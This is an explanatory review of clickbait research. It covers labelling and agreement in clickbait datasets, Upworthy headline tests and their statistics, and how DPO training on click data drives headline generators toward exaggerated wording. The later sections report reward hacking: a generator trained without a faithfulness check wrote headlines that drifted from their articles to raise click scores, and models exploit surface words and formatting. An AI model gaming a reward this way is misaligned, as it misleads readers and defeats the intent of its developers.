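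Pooling datasets with different shares of clickbait can create another shortcut, because a text's resemblance to one dataset becomes a clue to its label. Michaluk and colleagues combined the Webis tweets, about a quarter of which are clickbait, with 32,000 headlines from sites such as BuzzFeed and Upworthy. These headlines appear to be the collection Chawla and colleagues used, in which half are clickbait. Michaluk and colleagues also trained on a sample with equal numbers of clickbait and ordinary headlines, but this removes the clue only if the numbers are equal within each source.

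The safest remedy is to take clickbait and non-clickbait headlines from the same outlets and have people judge every headline. Potthast and colleagues did this, although Breitbart and BuzzFeed still supply a larger share of the clickbait than of the headlines overall.

### Agreement in newer datasets

In *What Makes You CLIC*, Anđelić, Šipek and colleagues (2025) built CLIC, a dataset of Croatian headlines published between 2000 and 2024, without singling out outlets known for clickbait. Eight volunteers labelled the headlines, with five judging each one as clickbait, not clickbait or invalid. After the researchers removed invalid entries and duplicates, 2,907 headlines remained. Of these, 1,536 (53%) were marked as clickbait by a majority of their annotators, though the researchers write "nearly half" in the abstract.

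The Webis judges could call a mildly baiting tweet "slightly clickbaiting", which counts as not clickbait once the scale is reduced to two labels, whereas the Croatian volunteers had to choose yes or no. The difference in shares therefore doesn't show that Croatian outlets bait twice as much as the publishers in the Webis corpus. The share in CLIC stayed near half throughout the period, but with an average of only about 116 headlines a year, a modest rise would be hard to see.

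Mordecki and colleagues tried to reduce disagreement by writing detailed rules. They sampled 3,500 tweets from 18 Spanish-language news outlets, at least 150 from each. The labellers could look up background information, and the rules settled many awkward cases in advance. For example, a question is not clickbait if the tweet answers it. A question that asks readers where they were when an athlete won an Olympic medal is also not clickbait, since no article could answer it. The three labellers first judged 100 tweets and discussed their differences.

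*YTClickbait21K* (2026) and *BanClickThumb* (2026) are recent YouTube datasets, the second made up of Bengali videos. The table lists how well judges agreed when choosing between two classes. *YTClickbait21K* uses Cohen's kappa, a related measure for two judges, averaged over pairs of judges. *BanClickThumb* uses both measures.

| Dataset | Material | Judges | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potthast and colleagues | English tweets | Five crowd workers per tweet | 0.36 |
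| Anđelić and colleagues | Croatian headlines | Five volunteers per headline | 0.53 |
| *YTClickbait21K* | YouTube videos | Several labellers, compared in pairs | 0.65 |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Headlines from five clickbait sites | At least three volunteers per headline | 0.79 |
| Mordecki and colleagues | Spanish-language tweets | Two of the paper's authors and a communication specialist | 0.83 |
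| *BanClickThumb* | Bengali YouTube titles and thumbnails | Labellers who discussed disagreements | 0.83–0.93 |

A higher kappa does not necessarily mean better labels. Two of the three people who labelled the Spanish tweets had helped write the rules, so their agreement suggests that the rules are clear, not that ordinary readers would apply them the same way. Labellers also agree more after discussing their labels, so a kappa calculated afterwards overstates how often people would agree independently.

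When labellers disagree because readers really do differ, stricter labelling rules hide those differences from anyone who needs to know how readers will react. A detector's uncertainty can't replace the missing judgements. Anđelić and colleagues found that the headlines that divided their volunteers were not necessarily the ones that were hard for their detector to classify.

The Webis and Croatian judges did not read the articles, so their labels record how baiting a teaser looks but cannot establish whether the article supports what the teaser implies. Anđelić and colleagues acknowledge that a sensational but accurate headline may get the wrong label. Potthast and colleagues archived the linked articles, so other researchers can compare them with the teasers.

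### Clickbait written by a language model

Researchers can also have a language model write the clickbait, which removes the need for judges. *An Interpretable Benchmark for Clickbait Detection and Tactic Attribution* starts from real headlines that its creators treat as ordinary. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite each one in several ways, using one or more of ten persuasion tactics, such as a curiosity gap, exaggeration or a provocative question. They labelled each rewrite with the tactics named in the instruction. The paper reports no check by human judges.

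Its own examples suggest that these labels are incomplete. GPT-4o turned "Meta AI spending plans cause share price slump" into "Why Did Meta's Huge AI Bet Send Its Stock Tumbling Overnight?" The only tactic recorded is a curiosity gap, although the new headline still gives the main fact, that the spending hurt the share price. The new headline is also a question, and "overnight" is an embellishment that the original doesn't support. A detector that correctly flagged the question would be penalised for it.

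Each rewrite covers the same story as its original, so a detector can't use the subject to tell the two classes apart, as it could if they came from different outlets. It could still use the writing style, because people wrote all the ordinary headlines and GPT-4o wrote all the clickbait. In both examples the paper prints, the original has normal sentence capitals and the rewrite capitalises almost every word, so a detector could separate them by capitalisation alone. To prevent this, researchers could have GPT-4o rewrite the ordinary headlines neutrally in the same format, and ask people to judge a sample of both.

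Synthetic examples are useful for testing whether a detector responds to a particular change, such as removing a name, and for supplying examples of rare tactics. They can also show what one model writes when asked for clickbait. But they provide no evidence of how common clickbait is, how editors write it or how readers perceive it. They also may not resemble the output of a generator trained on clicks, which may learn kinds of bait missing from the fixed list of tactics GPT-4o applied.

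## Whether clickbait wins clicks, and what it costs readers and publishers

A clickbait label records how people judge a headline, not how many would click. Publishers use clickbait because they expect it to win clicks, but it doesn't always. In Upworthy's tests, vaguer wording helped some headlines and hurt others, and the differences were usually small. Studies that count shares, or ask people whether they believe a headline, mostly find that clickbait does worse.

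### How to read a headline test

The two death-penalty headlines from Upworthy make a good worked example. To find out whether luck could explain the second headline's 38% lead (26 clicks from 2,974 impressions, against 19 from 3,017), an analyst starts by supposing that the headlines are equally attractive. Their shared click-through rate, r, is then best estimated from all the data: 45 clicks from 5,991 impressions, or 0.75%. The standard error is the typical size of a chance difference between the two measured rates:

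SE = √( r × (1 − r) × (1/3,017 + 1/2,974) ) ≈ 0.22 percentage points

The measured difference is 0.24 percentage points, about 1.1 times its standard error (z ≈ 1.1). Two equally attractive headlines would differ by at least this much by chance, in either direction, in about 27% of tests (p ≈ 0.27). Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if p is below 0.05, which requires a z of about 2.

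The result doesn't show that the headlines are equally good either. A 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 23% fewer clicks for the second headline to 150% more. If the second headline really gets 38% more clicks, Upworthy would have needed about 20,000 impressions per headline for an 80% chance of a significant result, but it had only about 3,000.

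Comparing more headlines produces more false winners. Five headlines make ten pairs, and even if all five are equally attractive, at least one pair will show a statistically significant difference in more than a quarter of tests. Editors who watch the counts and stop when one headline pulls ahead, as Upworthy's could, will pick false winners even more often. The winner's measured lead also tends to be larger than its real advantage, because the headline that comes first has usually had some luck. A developer who trains a generator on every winning headline is therefore training it partly on chance results.

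The two death-penalty headlines differ in several ways, and even a decisive test shows only which one won, not which difference mattered. Researchers address both problems by pooling thousands of tests, because luck mostly averages out and a feature that appears in many different headlines is easier to separate from the rest of the wording.

### The fault in Upworthy's random assignment

Pooling doesn't help if the website failed to assign headlines at random. J. Nathan Matias, who helped publish the Upworthy archive, describes how another scientist noticed that some tests had shown one headline suspiciously more often than the others. Statisticians call this a sample ratio mismatch. If a website shows two headlines with equal probability, a split of 3,017 to 2,974 is unremarkable, but a split of 3,300 to 2,700 would almost never happen by chance.

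The suspicious tests ran between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014. Upworthy's former engineers couldn't remember a change that would explain them, but they suggested the cause might be the cache, which stores copies of web pages to handle bursts of visitors. Matias's best guess is that the cache stored a page with one headline and showed that copy to everybody until it expired, then did the same with the next headline. One headline might then run at lunchtime and another in the late afternoon, so a difference in clicks could come from the time of day or the kind of reader. The imbalance varied with the hour at which Upworthy published the test, as we would expect if this explanation were right.

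The fault may affect 22% of the tests. Matias and his colleagues marked them in the data and advise against using them to study cause and effect. They alerted seven teams that had already published such research. All seven repeated their analyses without the suspect tests, and none of their findings changed materially. This makes sense if caching did not depend on the wording, because the fault would then add noise without favouring any style of headline. The fault matters more for individual pairs, so pairs from those months are better left out of a model's training data.

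### Vague and specific headlines

Experiments on curiosity headlines have given conflicting results. *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) lists nine earlier results comparing curiosity headlines with headlines that summarise the story. Curiosity headlines did significantly worse in three and significantly better in two, and the other four showed no clear difference. The results may conflict partly because the researchers measured different things, from real clicks to ratings of how much people wanted to read an article.

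Aubin Le Quéré and Matias suspected another reason. The earlier researchers had sorted headlines into two styles, but the information-gap theory implies that a headline can give away too little as well as too much. If so, withholding information could raise or lower clicks, depending on the headlines an experiment started with.

They tested this by scoring headlines for concreteness, meaning how far the words refer to things people can perceive. The score is an average of ratings that people gave to individual words in earlier research. "Tomato" has a rating of 5, "sound" 3.7 and "idea" 1.62. Names of people, places and organisations count as 5. The score leaves out common words such as "the" but includes pronouns and words such as "this", because writers use them to withhold information. A headline with two names and one other word, rated 3.92, scores (5 + 3.92 + 5) / 3 = 4.64. To check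 the method, 176 people rated 320 headlines. Their average ratings correlated at 0.61 with the scores, so the measure is usable but rough.

The study was a registered report, which means that the journal accepted the plan before the researchers ran the main analysis. They compared headlines only if they belonged to the same test and had appeared with the same picture. This left 8,977 experiments with 35,910 headlines. Their statistical model estimates how the effect of concreteness changes with the average score of all the headlines in the test:

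effect of a more concrete headline = 0.168 − 0.058 × average concreteness of the test

The effect is the change in clicks, on a logarithmic scale, when a headline's concreteness rises by two standard deviations, so 0.05 means roughly 5% more clicks. It is positive when the test's average concreteness is low, zero at about 2.9 and negative above that.

In the vaguest tests, the model predicts a click-through rate of 0.91% for a fairly concrete headline and 0.86% for a fairly vague one. In the most concrete tests, it predicts 1.06% for the concrete headline and 1.17% for the vague one. More concrete wording had a significant advantage only in the 8.7% of tests with an average concreteness below 2.58, while vaguer wording had one in the 50.9% with an average above 3.06. Between those two averages, concreteness made no clear difference.

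These effects are far too small for an editor to detect in a single test. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between click rates of 1.06% and 1.17%, a website would need about 143,000 impressions for each headline. Upworthy's headlines averaged about 3,600.

The results support the idea that vagueness helps only up to a point. They also favour clickbait more than the paper's title suggests, since vaguer wording was the better choice in about half of the tests, on a site already known for vague headlines. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias warn that this imbalance may be specific to Upworthy, whose readers may have had an unusual taste for such headlines.

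There are two further reasons for caution. Upworthy randomly assigned headlines within a test, but it didn't randomly choose which articles got concrete headlines and which got vague ones. Those articles may have differed in subject, which may have affected how readers responded to detail. Concrete headlines can also be clickbait. "A plumber opened the tank and found this" is concrete but doesn't tell readers what was found, while "Inflation is easing" is abstract but gives the news.

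This explanation for why the earlier experiments conflict is plausible but unproven, because Aubin Le Quéré and Matias tested it on Upworthy's headlines and not on those from the earlier experiments. It does show why there is no single answer to whether curiosity headlines work. A publisher may gain clicks by withholding something if its headlines already reveal everything, or by adding a name if they are already cryptic.

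### Words that win clicks

In *The Language That Drives Engagement*, Banerjee and Urminsky (2025) looked beyond concreteness to many other features that psychologists or marketing advisers had recommended, and tested them on thousands of Upworthy experiments. They first asked people to confirm that their software measured the intended qualities. Overall, the features did affect clicks, but not always in the direction that the research or advice had predicted. Following some standard headline tips may therefore reduce clicks.

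Robertson and colleagues found that negative words raised the click-through rate and positive words lowered it in 22,743 Upworthy tests. Matias reports that the result was almost unchanged without the tests that may have had faulty random assignment. Negative wording isn't necessarily clickbait, since some news is bad. But a publisher that rewards clicks gives writers a reason to choose the bleaker of two accurate descriptions, or to make a story sound worse than it is.

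Another team, whose findings Matias also summarises, compared 24,333 pairs of headlines. Longer headlines won more clicks, as did those with negative emotion words, "a" or "an", and pronouns such as "I", "she" and "they". Headlines with "we" won fewer. The result for "she" fits the idea of withholding information, and so does the result for "a", since "a senator" is less specific than "the senator from Ohio". The difference between "I" and "we" needs another explanation, perhaps that readers like personal stories.

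Simple wording can win clicks without harming readers, because a simplified headline can still give the main fact. Harvard Magazine describes research by Todd Rogers, Hillary Shulman and David Markowitz on headlines from *The Washington Post* and Upworthy. Headlines with short, common words attracted more readers than complex ones, both in controlled experiments and in real tests. Some readers couldn't remember the complex headlines a few minutes later.

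Results from outside Upworthy are harder to interpret. In *Seeing Is Not Always Believing*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2020) studied 7,481 articles with clickbait headlines from a Chinese media company that runs more than 500 accounts on the messaging app WeChat. They measured how strongly each headline used four devices. They report that articles got more clicks when their headlines used more exaggeration, insinuation or visual devices such as symbols, numbers and pictures. Puzzles (questions and unexplained pronouns) made no significant difference.

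The headlines belonged to different articles, so exciting subjects may have attracted both the clicks and the exaggeration. Zhang and colleagues also adjusted for each article's likes and shares, which can distort the headline's estimated effect because readers usually like or share an article after opening it. Every headline in the sample counted as clickbait, so the results can't show whether clickbait drew more clicks than ordinary headlines.

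### Curiosity in controlled experiments

Clickbait is supposed to work by making people curious. *Does Clickbait Actually Attract More Clicks?* (Molina, Sundar and colleagues, 2021) tested this. In the first study, 149 people each saw eight headlines. Seven had one typical clickbait feature each, such as a list, a question or a superlative, and the eighth had none. Participants pressed "read more" if they would probably open the article and "share" if they would probably pass it on. No article opened, so both buttons recorded only what participants intended to do.

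Plain headlines, those without a clickbait feature, got the most "read more" presses, 84 from 149 people. Lists got 77, headlines with words such as "why" got 74, and those with words such as "this" got 71, but these differences from the plain headlines could easily be due to chance. Headlines with superlatives, questions or verbs such as "must" got significantly fewer presses, between 55 and 65. Sharing did not differ significantly. On a seven-point scale, plain headlines averaged 4.48 for curiosity, and the clickbait types averaged between 3.51 and 4.12.

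This first study has a serious weakness, because the headlines were about different stories. One of the plain political headlines was "Associated Press Reveals Secret Deal Allowing Iran To Expand Nuke Program!", while a headline in the "must" group was "We Must Change Park Ranger Uniforms to Make Illegal Aliens Feel Better". People may simply have found a nuclear deal more interesting than uniforms. The Iran headline isn't very plain either, and might well count as clickbait under a definition that includes exaggeration.

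The second study dealt with this by using the same story for everyone. Molina and colleagues randomly gave each participant one of eight headlines, which differed only in the clickbait feature, and then asked them to read the article. The clickbait headlines again aroused no more curiosity than the ordinary one.

The two studies are good evidence that typical clickbait wording doesn't automatically make people curious. They are weaker evidence about withholding the main fact, since a headline can contain a question word or a superlative and still state that fact. Molina and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people skipped articles because the headline either gave everything away or revealed too little to interest them. That fits the pattern in Upworthy's click data.

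### Likes, comments and shares

Reactions on social media are easier for outsiders to collect than clicks, because they are public, but they measure something different. Molina and colleagues cite an analysis of Twitter in which nearly 60% of shared links got no clicks. Sharing a link also means recommending it to friends, so people may hesitate to share something that looks low-quality even if they enjoyed it.

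Clickbait seems to be shared less than other articles. *Did clickbait crack the code on virality?* (Mukherjee, Dutta and De Bruyn, 2022) combined data on 19,386 articles from 27 large online publishers with their share counts on Twitter, and found that clickbait articles got far fewer shares on average. Publishers may save clickbait headlines for weaker articles, which would produce the same pattern, but the difference remained large after a statistical adjustment for this. The adjustment depends on assumptions, so it is less convincing than random assignment would be.

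*Analyzing Sensationalism in News on Twitter (X)* found that, among 25,600 tweets from BuzzFeed, *Huffington Post*, *USA Today* and the *L.A. Times*, those with more sensational features got more likes. Sensational wording and clickbait only partly overlap, so this doesn't contradict the different pattern for shares. Shin and colleagues' Facebook study found a similar split, with rage bait spreading well and information bait doing badly.

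In the newest experiment, *The clickbait paradox*, Vijaykumar (2026) showed 203 adults mock social media posts that were either true or false and either in a clickbait style or not. Participants rated how likely they would be to like, comment on and share each post. Ratings were low for all the posts and lower still for clickbait. Clickbait reduced ratings mainly among people who knew more about how news media work. False posts also got lower ratings for likes and comments, but not for shares.

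Participants said what they expected to do, and Vijaykumar didn't measure clicks. People may not know that they would respond to clickbait, or may be reluctant to admit it. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what people think of clickbait than of how they respond to it.

### Why both sides have evidence

The evidence that clickbait works comes mainly from clicks, while the evidence that it fails comes mainly from shares, stated intentions and ratings of curiosity. The table lists what each group of researchers measured.

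| Researchers or study | Outcome | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aubin Le Quéré and Matias | Clicks in randomised tests | More and less concrete headlines for one article | Vaguer wording won when the headlines were concrete and lost when they were vague |
| Robertson and colleagues | Clicks in randomised tests | Headlines with more or fewer negative words | Negative words won |
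| Zhang and colleagues | Clicks on published articles | Clickbait headlines with stronger or weaker devices | More clicks with exaggeration, but not with puzzles |
| Molina and colleagues, first study | Presses of a "read more" button | Headlines for different stories | Plain headlines did as well or better |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Shares on Twitter | Clickbait and other articles | Far fewer shares for clickbait |
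| *Analyzing Sensationalism in News on Twitter (X)* | Likes on Twitter | Tweets with more or fewer sensational features | More likes for sensational tweets |
| Vijaykumar | Stated likelihood of liking, commenting and sharing | Mock posts in two styles | Lower for clickbait |

Differing definitions of clickbait make the evidence harder to interpret. Molina and colleagues noticed that ordinary headlines tended to do better in experiments, while clickbait tended to do better in studies that used software to identify it. The software may be part of the reason, since they found in their third study that detectors often disagree about the same headline. Some of clickbait's apparent advantage could come from other things a detector picks up, such as celebrity news.

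The randomised Upworthy tests deserve the most weight on whether clickbait wins clicks, because real readers chose what to open without knowing that researchers would study them, and the competing headlines led to the same article. In many of the tests, holding something back did win clicks, but the typical gain was a few per cent. More bait did not always bring more clicks, since headlines that were already vague lost clicks when they became vaguer.

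The evidence on shares can't overturn this, but it matters to a publisher that relies on readers to spread its stories. A headline that gets 5% more clicks from each audience may reach fewer people overall if the audience stops sharing it.

### What readers lose

Clickbait can waste readers' clicks and also make people doubt things that are true. In Vijaykumar's experiment, participants rated clickbait posts as less truthful and less credible than posts in an ordinary style. The effect was stronger for accurate posts than for false ones, possibly because people already doubted many of the false posts, which left less room for their ratings to fall. A publisher therefore has more credibility to lose by using clickbait for an accurate story than for a false one.

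People who knew less about news media were more likely to find clickbait posts credible. Clickbait therefore seems to put off some readers who are good at judging news, while misleading some who aren't into trusting it more than they should. In the first study by Molina and colleagues, participants also rated clickbait headlines as less credible than plain ones. The plain headlines scored 4.02 out of 7 and the clickbait types between 3.25 and 3.74, although the comparison again involved different stories.

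A misleading headline can also affect what people learn from an article. In *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning*, participants understood and recognised the most information when they read a full article under an accurate headline. A correction in the article was probably not enough to undo the effect of a clickbait headline. This weakens the common defence that readers of an exaggerated headline will get the real story once they click, and those who read only the headline never see the correction.

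Readers notice misleading headlines from established publishers, not only from obscure websites. AdNews' *Trust in news is being eroded by clickbait headlines* (2026) describes a study in which 55 Australian adults recorded examples of online content. They judged 322 of 1,564 items false, misleading or untrustworthy. More than two-thirds of these were text, especially headlines on social media. Mainstream outlets that used clickbait-style headlines were among the most common sources. The study can't show how common misleading content is, because it had few participants and they were asked to look out for it.

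### What publishers lose

A publisher that wins clicks but loses shares may also lose future readers, because social networks use reactions to decide which posts to show. *Click me…!*, a study of clickbait on social media, cites Facebook's 2018 announcement that it would favour posts likely to lead to discussion, shares or reactions. Pages whose posts rarely drew these responses would reach fewer people.

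Ordinary A/B tests cannot detect a loss of trust in the publisher. A website that tests several headlines a day shows most of its regular visitors both clickbait and plain headlines. If someone tires of the clickbait and stops visiting, both kinds of headline lose a reader, so the comparison between them stays the same. Each test can correctly identify the headline with more clicks while the total number of visitors falls.

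Zhang and colleagues looked for this loss in a second study. They followed 202 of the company's WeChat accounts, each with at least 50,000 subscribers, and collected 2,424 monthly records. The average account published about 71 clickbait headlines a month, but the number ranged from 9 to 420. The researchers compared each month's count with the account's number of unique visitors the following month.

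Zhang and colleagues report an inverted U-shaped relationship between clickbait and visitors. Accounts gained visitors as they published more clickbait, but beyond a certain amount, more clickbait was associated with fewer visitors. The curve was sharper for older accounts. They suggest that readers become annoyed and leave, and that older accounts have more established readers to lose.

The result is plausible but weak. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully established cause and effect. An account that is already losing readers might publish more clickbait to win them back, which would make clickbait look like the cause of the decline. The researchers also compared one month with the next, so they didn't track whether the same readers left after long exposure.

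The published statistics may also be inconsistent. The results tables print a second number in brackets next to each estimated effect. In tables of this kind, these numbers are normally standard errors. If they are here, the estimates are too uncertain for the significance levels the paper reports. For example, the estimate for the downward bend of the curve is −0.007, with 0.004 in brackets. That gives a z of about −1.75, which is not significant at the usual 5% level, but the paper marks the estimate as significant at 1%. The estimates for exaggeration and insinuation in the first WeChat study have the same problem.

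A publisher could test whether clickbait drives readers away over time by randomly assigning readers, rather than headlines, to two groups. For several months, one group would see clickbait headlines and the other would see plain headlines for the same articles. The publisher would then count how many people in each group were still visiting. This would take longer than randomising headlines and require a way to recognise returning readers, but it would measure lost visits as well as extra clicks.

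## How training on clicks moves a headline generator towards clickbait

In Upworthy's tests, headlines that withheld information typically gained a few per cent more clicks, when they gained any. Training a headline generator on the same tests can change its wording far more. In the best-documented case, fine-tuning raised the share of headlines containing the word "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%. Much of this amplification comes from the training method.

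### From a headline test to preference pairs

*LOLA* gives the results of an Upworthy test of three headlines about fracking in New York:

- "New York's Last Chance To Preserve Its Water Supply" got 15 clicks from 2,675 impressions (0.56%).
- "How YOU Can Help New York Stay Un-Fracked In Under 5 Minutes" got 19 clicks from 2,639 impressions (0.72%).
- A headline calling Yoko Ono "The Only Thing Standing Between New York And Catastrophic Gas Fracking" got 34 clicks from 2,734 impressions (1.24%).

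These headlines make three preference pairs. The Yoko Ono headline, easily the most exaggerated, wins both of its pairs, so it is the chosen text in each. A basic preference pair records which headline won but not by how much, so a lead of four clicks (19 against 15) counts the same as a lead of 19. Only the difference between the Yoko Ono and "Last Chance" headlines is statistically significant.

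This test is fairly typical. Upworthy's headline tests yield 140,655 pairs, and the click-through rates differ significantly in only 28% of them.

### From pairs to a reward

The next step turns wins and losses into scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, use a standard formula for this, the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every headline y for an article x a reward, r(x, y). The chance that one headline beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

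P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give each headline a 50% chance. A reward difference of 0.47 gives the headline with the higher reward a chance of about 62%, and a difference of 2.2 gives it 90%.

Developers who use a separate reward model train it to make these probabilities fit the recorded results as closely as possible. In *Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this at the Chinese internet company Baidu with 8 million pairs from its logs. Their reward model takes as input the article's content, the headline, and measurements such as the headline's length and amount of punctuation.

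### What the training aims at

The generator's training has two aims that pull against each other, to earn a high average reward and to stay close to the reference model. A number called β sets the balance between them. For any given reward, the best compromise is:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

- x is the article, together with the instruction to write a headline.
- y is one possible headline.
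- π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference model writes y for that article.
- π*(y | x) is the probability that the ideally trained generator writes it.
- r(x, y) is the headline's reward.
- β is a positive number that sets how strongly the training resists change.
- Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities of all possible headlines for the article add up to 1.

A headline's new probability is therefore proportional to its old probability times exp(reward / β). The smaller β is, the more a given difference in reward shifts probability towards the headline with the higher reward.

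DPO aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula so that the reward equals β × log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) plus a term that depends only on the article. The two headlines in a pair share an article, so this term cancels out of the difference between their rewards. Putting that difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the DPO loss, a number that training tries to make small:

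loss = −log σ( β × log[ π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − β × log[ π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] )

Here y_w is the winning headline, y_l is the losing one, π is the generator being trained, and log is the natural logarithm. Training lowers the average loss over all the pairs.

The generator starts out identical to the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the Yoko Ono headline and halving that of the "Last Chance" headline lowers the loss only to 0.63. At the same β, the Yoko Ono headline's probability would have to grow about 3.5 billion times relative to the other's for the formula to give it a 90% chance of winning. Such ratios are possible because the probability of any exact headline is tiny.

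The loss on a single pair keeps falling as the ratio grows, so one pair alone never limits the ratio. The limit comes from other pairs in which the losing headline used similar wording, or from the developer stopping the training.

The choice of reference model also affects the result. DPO was designed for pairs of texts that the reference model wrote, but Upworthy's editors wrote the headlines in its archive. In such cases, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning the model on the winning texts, then using it as the reference. Following this advice discourages the generator from moving away from a model that already imitates Upworthy's winning headlines.

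### The rise of "shocking"

In *From What Works to Why It Works*, Tong Wang, K. Sudhir and Hengguang Zhou fine-tuned a generator in this standard way, using 23,437 headlines from A/B tests. Besides the rise of "shocking" to 43.7% of generated headlines, they found more hyperbole and a narrower vocabulary. According to Sudhir's slides, plain DPO made clickbait phrases 10 to 25 times as frequent. The five most common words became overused, while rarer words, apparently those outside the 500 most common, almost disappeared.

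The optimum formula can show how large a preference would produce such a rise. The following illustrative calculation is not from Wang, Sudhir and Zhou. It divides headlines into those with "shocking" and those without, gives every headline in a group the same reward, and assumes that training reaches the optimum.

1. Before training, the odds of a headline containing "shocking" are 0.007 / 0.993, or about 0.0071.
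2. After training, they are 0.437 / 0.563, or about 0.78.
3. The odds have grown about 110 times, so exp(reward difference / β) = 110.
4. The natural logarithm of 110 is 4.7, so the reward difference is 4.7 × β.
5. If β is 0.1, the reward difference is 0.47, which the Bradley–Terry formula turns into a win rate of about 62%.

So a word that won only 62% of its comparisons could end up in nearly half of all headlines. The required win rate depends heavily on β, which Wang, Sudhir and Zhou's abstract does not give:

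| Assumed β | Reward difference | Win rate needed to go from 0.7% to 43.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.235 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 62% |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 2.35 | 91% |

The formula multiplies a word's odds of appearing by its odds of winning raised to the power 1/β. A 62% win rate means odds of about 1.6 to 1. With β at 0.1, those odds are raised to the tenth power, which gives 110. Phrases that won 56% to 58% of their comparisons would become 10 to 25 times as common. With β at 1, a 62% win rate would raise "shocking" only from 0.7% to about 1.1%.

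The win rate can also greatly exaggerate the advantage in clicks. Suppose two headlines are equally attractive, except that one contains a word that brings in 6% more clicks. In a test of Upworthy's usual size, with about 50 clicks per headline, the headline with that word would win about 62% of the time. At a β of 0.1, that advantage would be enough to multiply the word's odds by 110, even though no editor could detect it in a single test.

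The same exponent can narrow the vocabulary. A word that wins 45% of its comparisons is only slightly unpopular, but with β at 0.1 its odds fall to about 13% of what they were, and words that do slightly better than average replace it.

Real training won't follow this arithmetic exactly. Developers usually stop training before the model reaches the optimum, and changing one headline's probability also affects similar headlines. The higher reward may also be due to something that often accompanies "shocking" rather than the word itself. Still, the calculation shows that training can cause a huge change in wording even if readers don't strongly prefer clickbait.

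### Noise in the pairs

The formula explains how a small preference can produce a large drift, but not why the drift leads to clickbait. Luck in the tests can't be the main reason, because chance wins should be as common for headlines containing "timetable" as for those containing "shocking". Chance wins are still an obvious source of overfitting, which Sudhir (2026), in *Improving GenAI Content by Teaching AI the Why*, lists among the risks of training on test results. If a word has no effect on readers and appears in 20 pairs, there is a 13% chance that the headline containing it wins in at least 13 of them. Among thousands of rare words, hundreds could therefore appear to attract clicks.

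Companies' rules for picking the winner of a click test can make the training data very noisy. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Let AI Entertain You*, trained a reward model for Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, on tests of email subject lines. They named a winner if the click-through rates differed by more than about 10% and Nextdoor had sent the post at least 300 times. If one email in ten led to a click, 300 emails would bring 30 clicks, so a difference of one or two clicks could decide the winner.

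DPO gives such mistakes extra influence because, at each step, it puts more weight on pairs that the generator's current probabilities rank in the opposite order to the click results. Rafailov and colleagues found that the text could degenerate without this weighting. But when a pair's result was due to chance, the generator may rank the pair differently because it has correctly learned what readers usually prefer. DPO then trains it more strongly towards the headline that readers usually like less.

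Keeping only the pairs with a statistically significant difference in clicks would remove much of the noise, but it could make the drift worse. The word that brings 6% more clicks wins 62% of all its comparisons, but it would win about 80% of the significant ones, because a headline with an advantage wins by a significant margin more often than one with a disadvantage. The filtered pairs would therefore make the same small preference look much stronger. Headlines in real tests also differ in other ways, which would weaken this effect without reversing it. A developer who filters the pairs may need a larger β to compensate.

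### Surface words that go with winning

If "shocking" often appears in winning headlines, the generator can easily lower its loss by raising the word's probability, whether or not the word won the clicks. Readers might have clicked because of a surprising fact that the editor described as shocking. The generator can use the word for any article, including those that contain no such fact.

Preference data for chatbots has the same problem. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, found that human judges, GPT-4 and leading reward models strongly favour formatting such as lists, links, bold text and emojis. Language models can exploit this to climb chatbot rankings. Zeng and colleagues considered removing pairs of nearly identical subject lines from Nextdoor's data, but kept them because an emoji or a final "..." can be the only difference between the winner and the loser.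 Such pairs help a reward model predict clicks, but they can also train it to score a subject line higher for adding "..." without changing the content.

Upworthy's editors presumably used "shocking" where they thought it suited the story. Tests of those headlines can show whether the word increased clicks on those stories, but not how it would affect clicks on an article about recycling. A generator that has learned to favour the word can use it for both kinds of article.

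### A reward that leaves out the article

Overselling carries no penalty in a headline test, and giving the generator the article's text does not change that. Sudhir's team collected the articles behind Upworthy's headlines, but the standard training still produced clickbait. The generator can find something in the article to exaggerate, and the preference labels do not penalise exaggeration.

Chen and colleagues tested Baidu's reward, which does take the article into account. It combined predicted clicks with a check that the article supports the headline, a bonus for differing from the original headline and another for variety among the candidates. They removed some of these parts in turn and used a separate program to measure how well each version's headlines agreed with the articles.

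| Version of the generator | Predicted click score | Agreement with the article |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on examples only, with no reward | 9.16 | 75.66 |
| Full reward | 11.38 | 80.17 |
| No variety bonus | 11.29 | 79.32 |
| No faithfulness check | 12.79 | 47.32 |
| Neither | 12.86 | 44.32 |

Without the faithfulness check, the predicted click score rose by 12% while agreement with the article fell by 33 points, which Chen and colleagues call reward hacking. The result is the clearest evidence that leaving the article out of the reward causes drift, because they changed only one part of the reward.

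The click scores come from the same reward model that was used to train the generator, and Chen and colleagues report no live test of the unfaithful headlines, so real readers may not have clicked on them more often. Still, the experiment shows that the generator learned to score higher by departing from the article, and that the click score included no penalty for doing so.

Removing the variety bonus also nearly doubled the measured similarity between candidate headlines for the same article, from 9.93 to 19.73. But the version trained only on examples scored 18.02, so headlines can be repetitive without training on clicks.

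### Readers who get used to the wording

A headline test measures how readers respond to a word given how often they were seeing it at the time. Readers who see "shocking" once in 140 headlines may notice it. If it appears in almost every second headline, they may learn to ignore it, but the old test results will still show it winning clicks. Because of this habituation, the drift towards clickbait may bring fewer clicks than the reward predicts, but habituation doesn't cause the drift.

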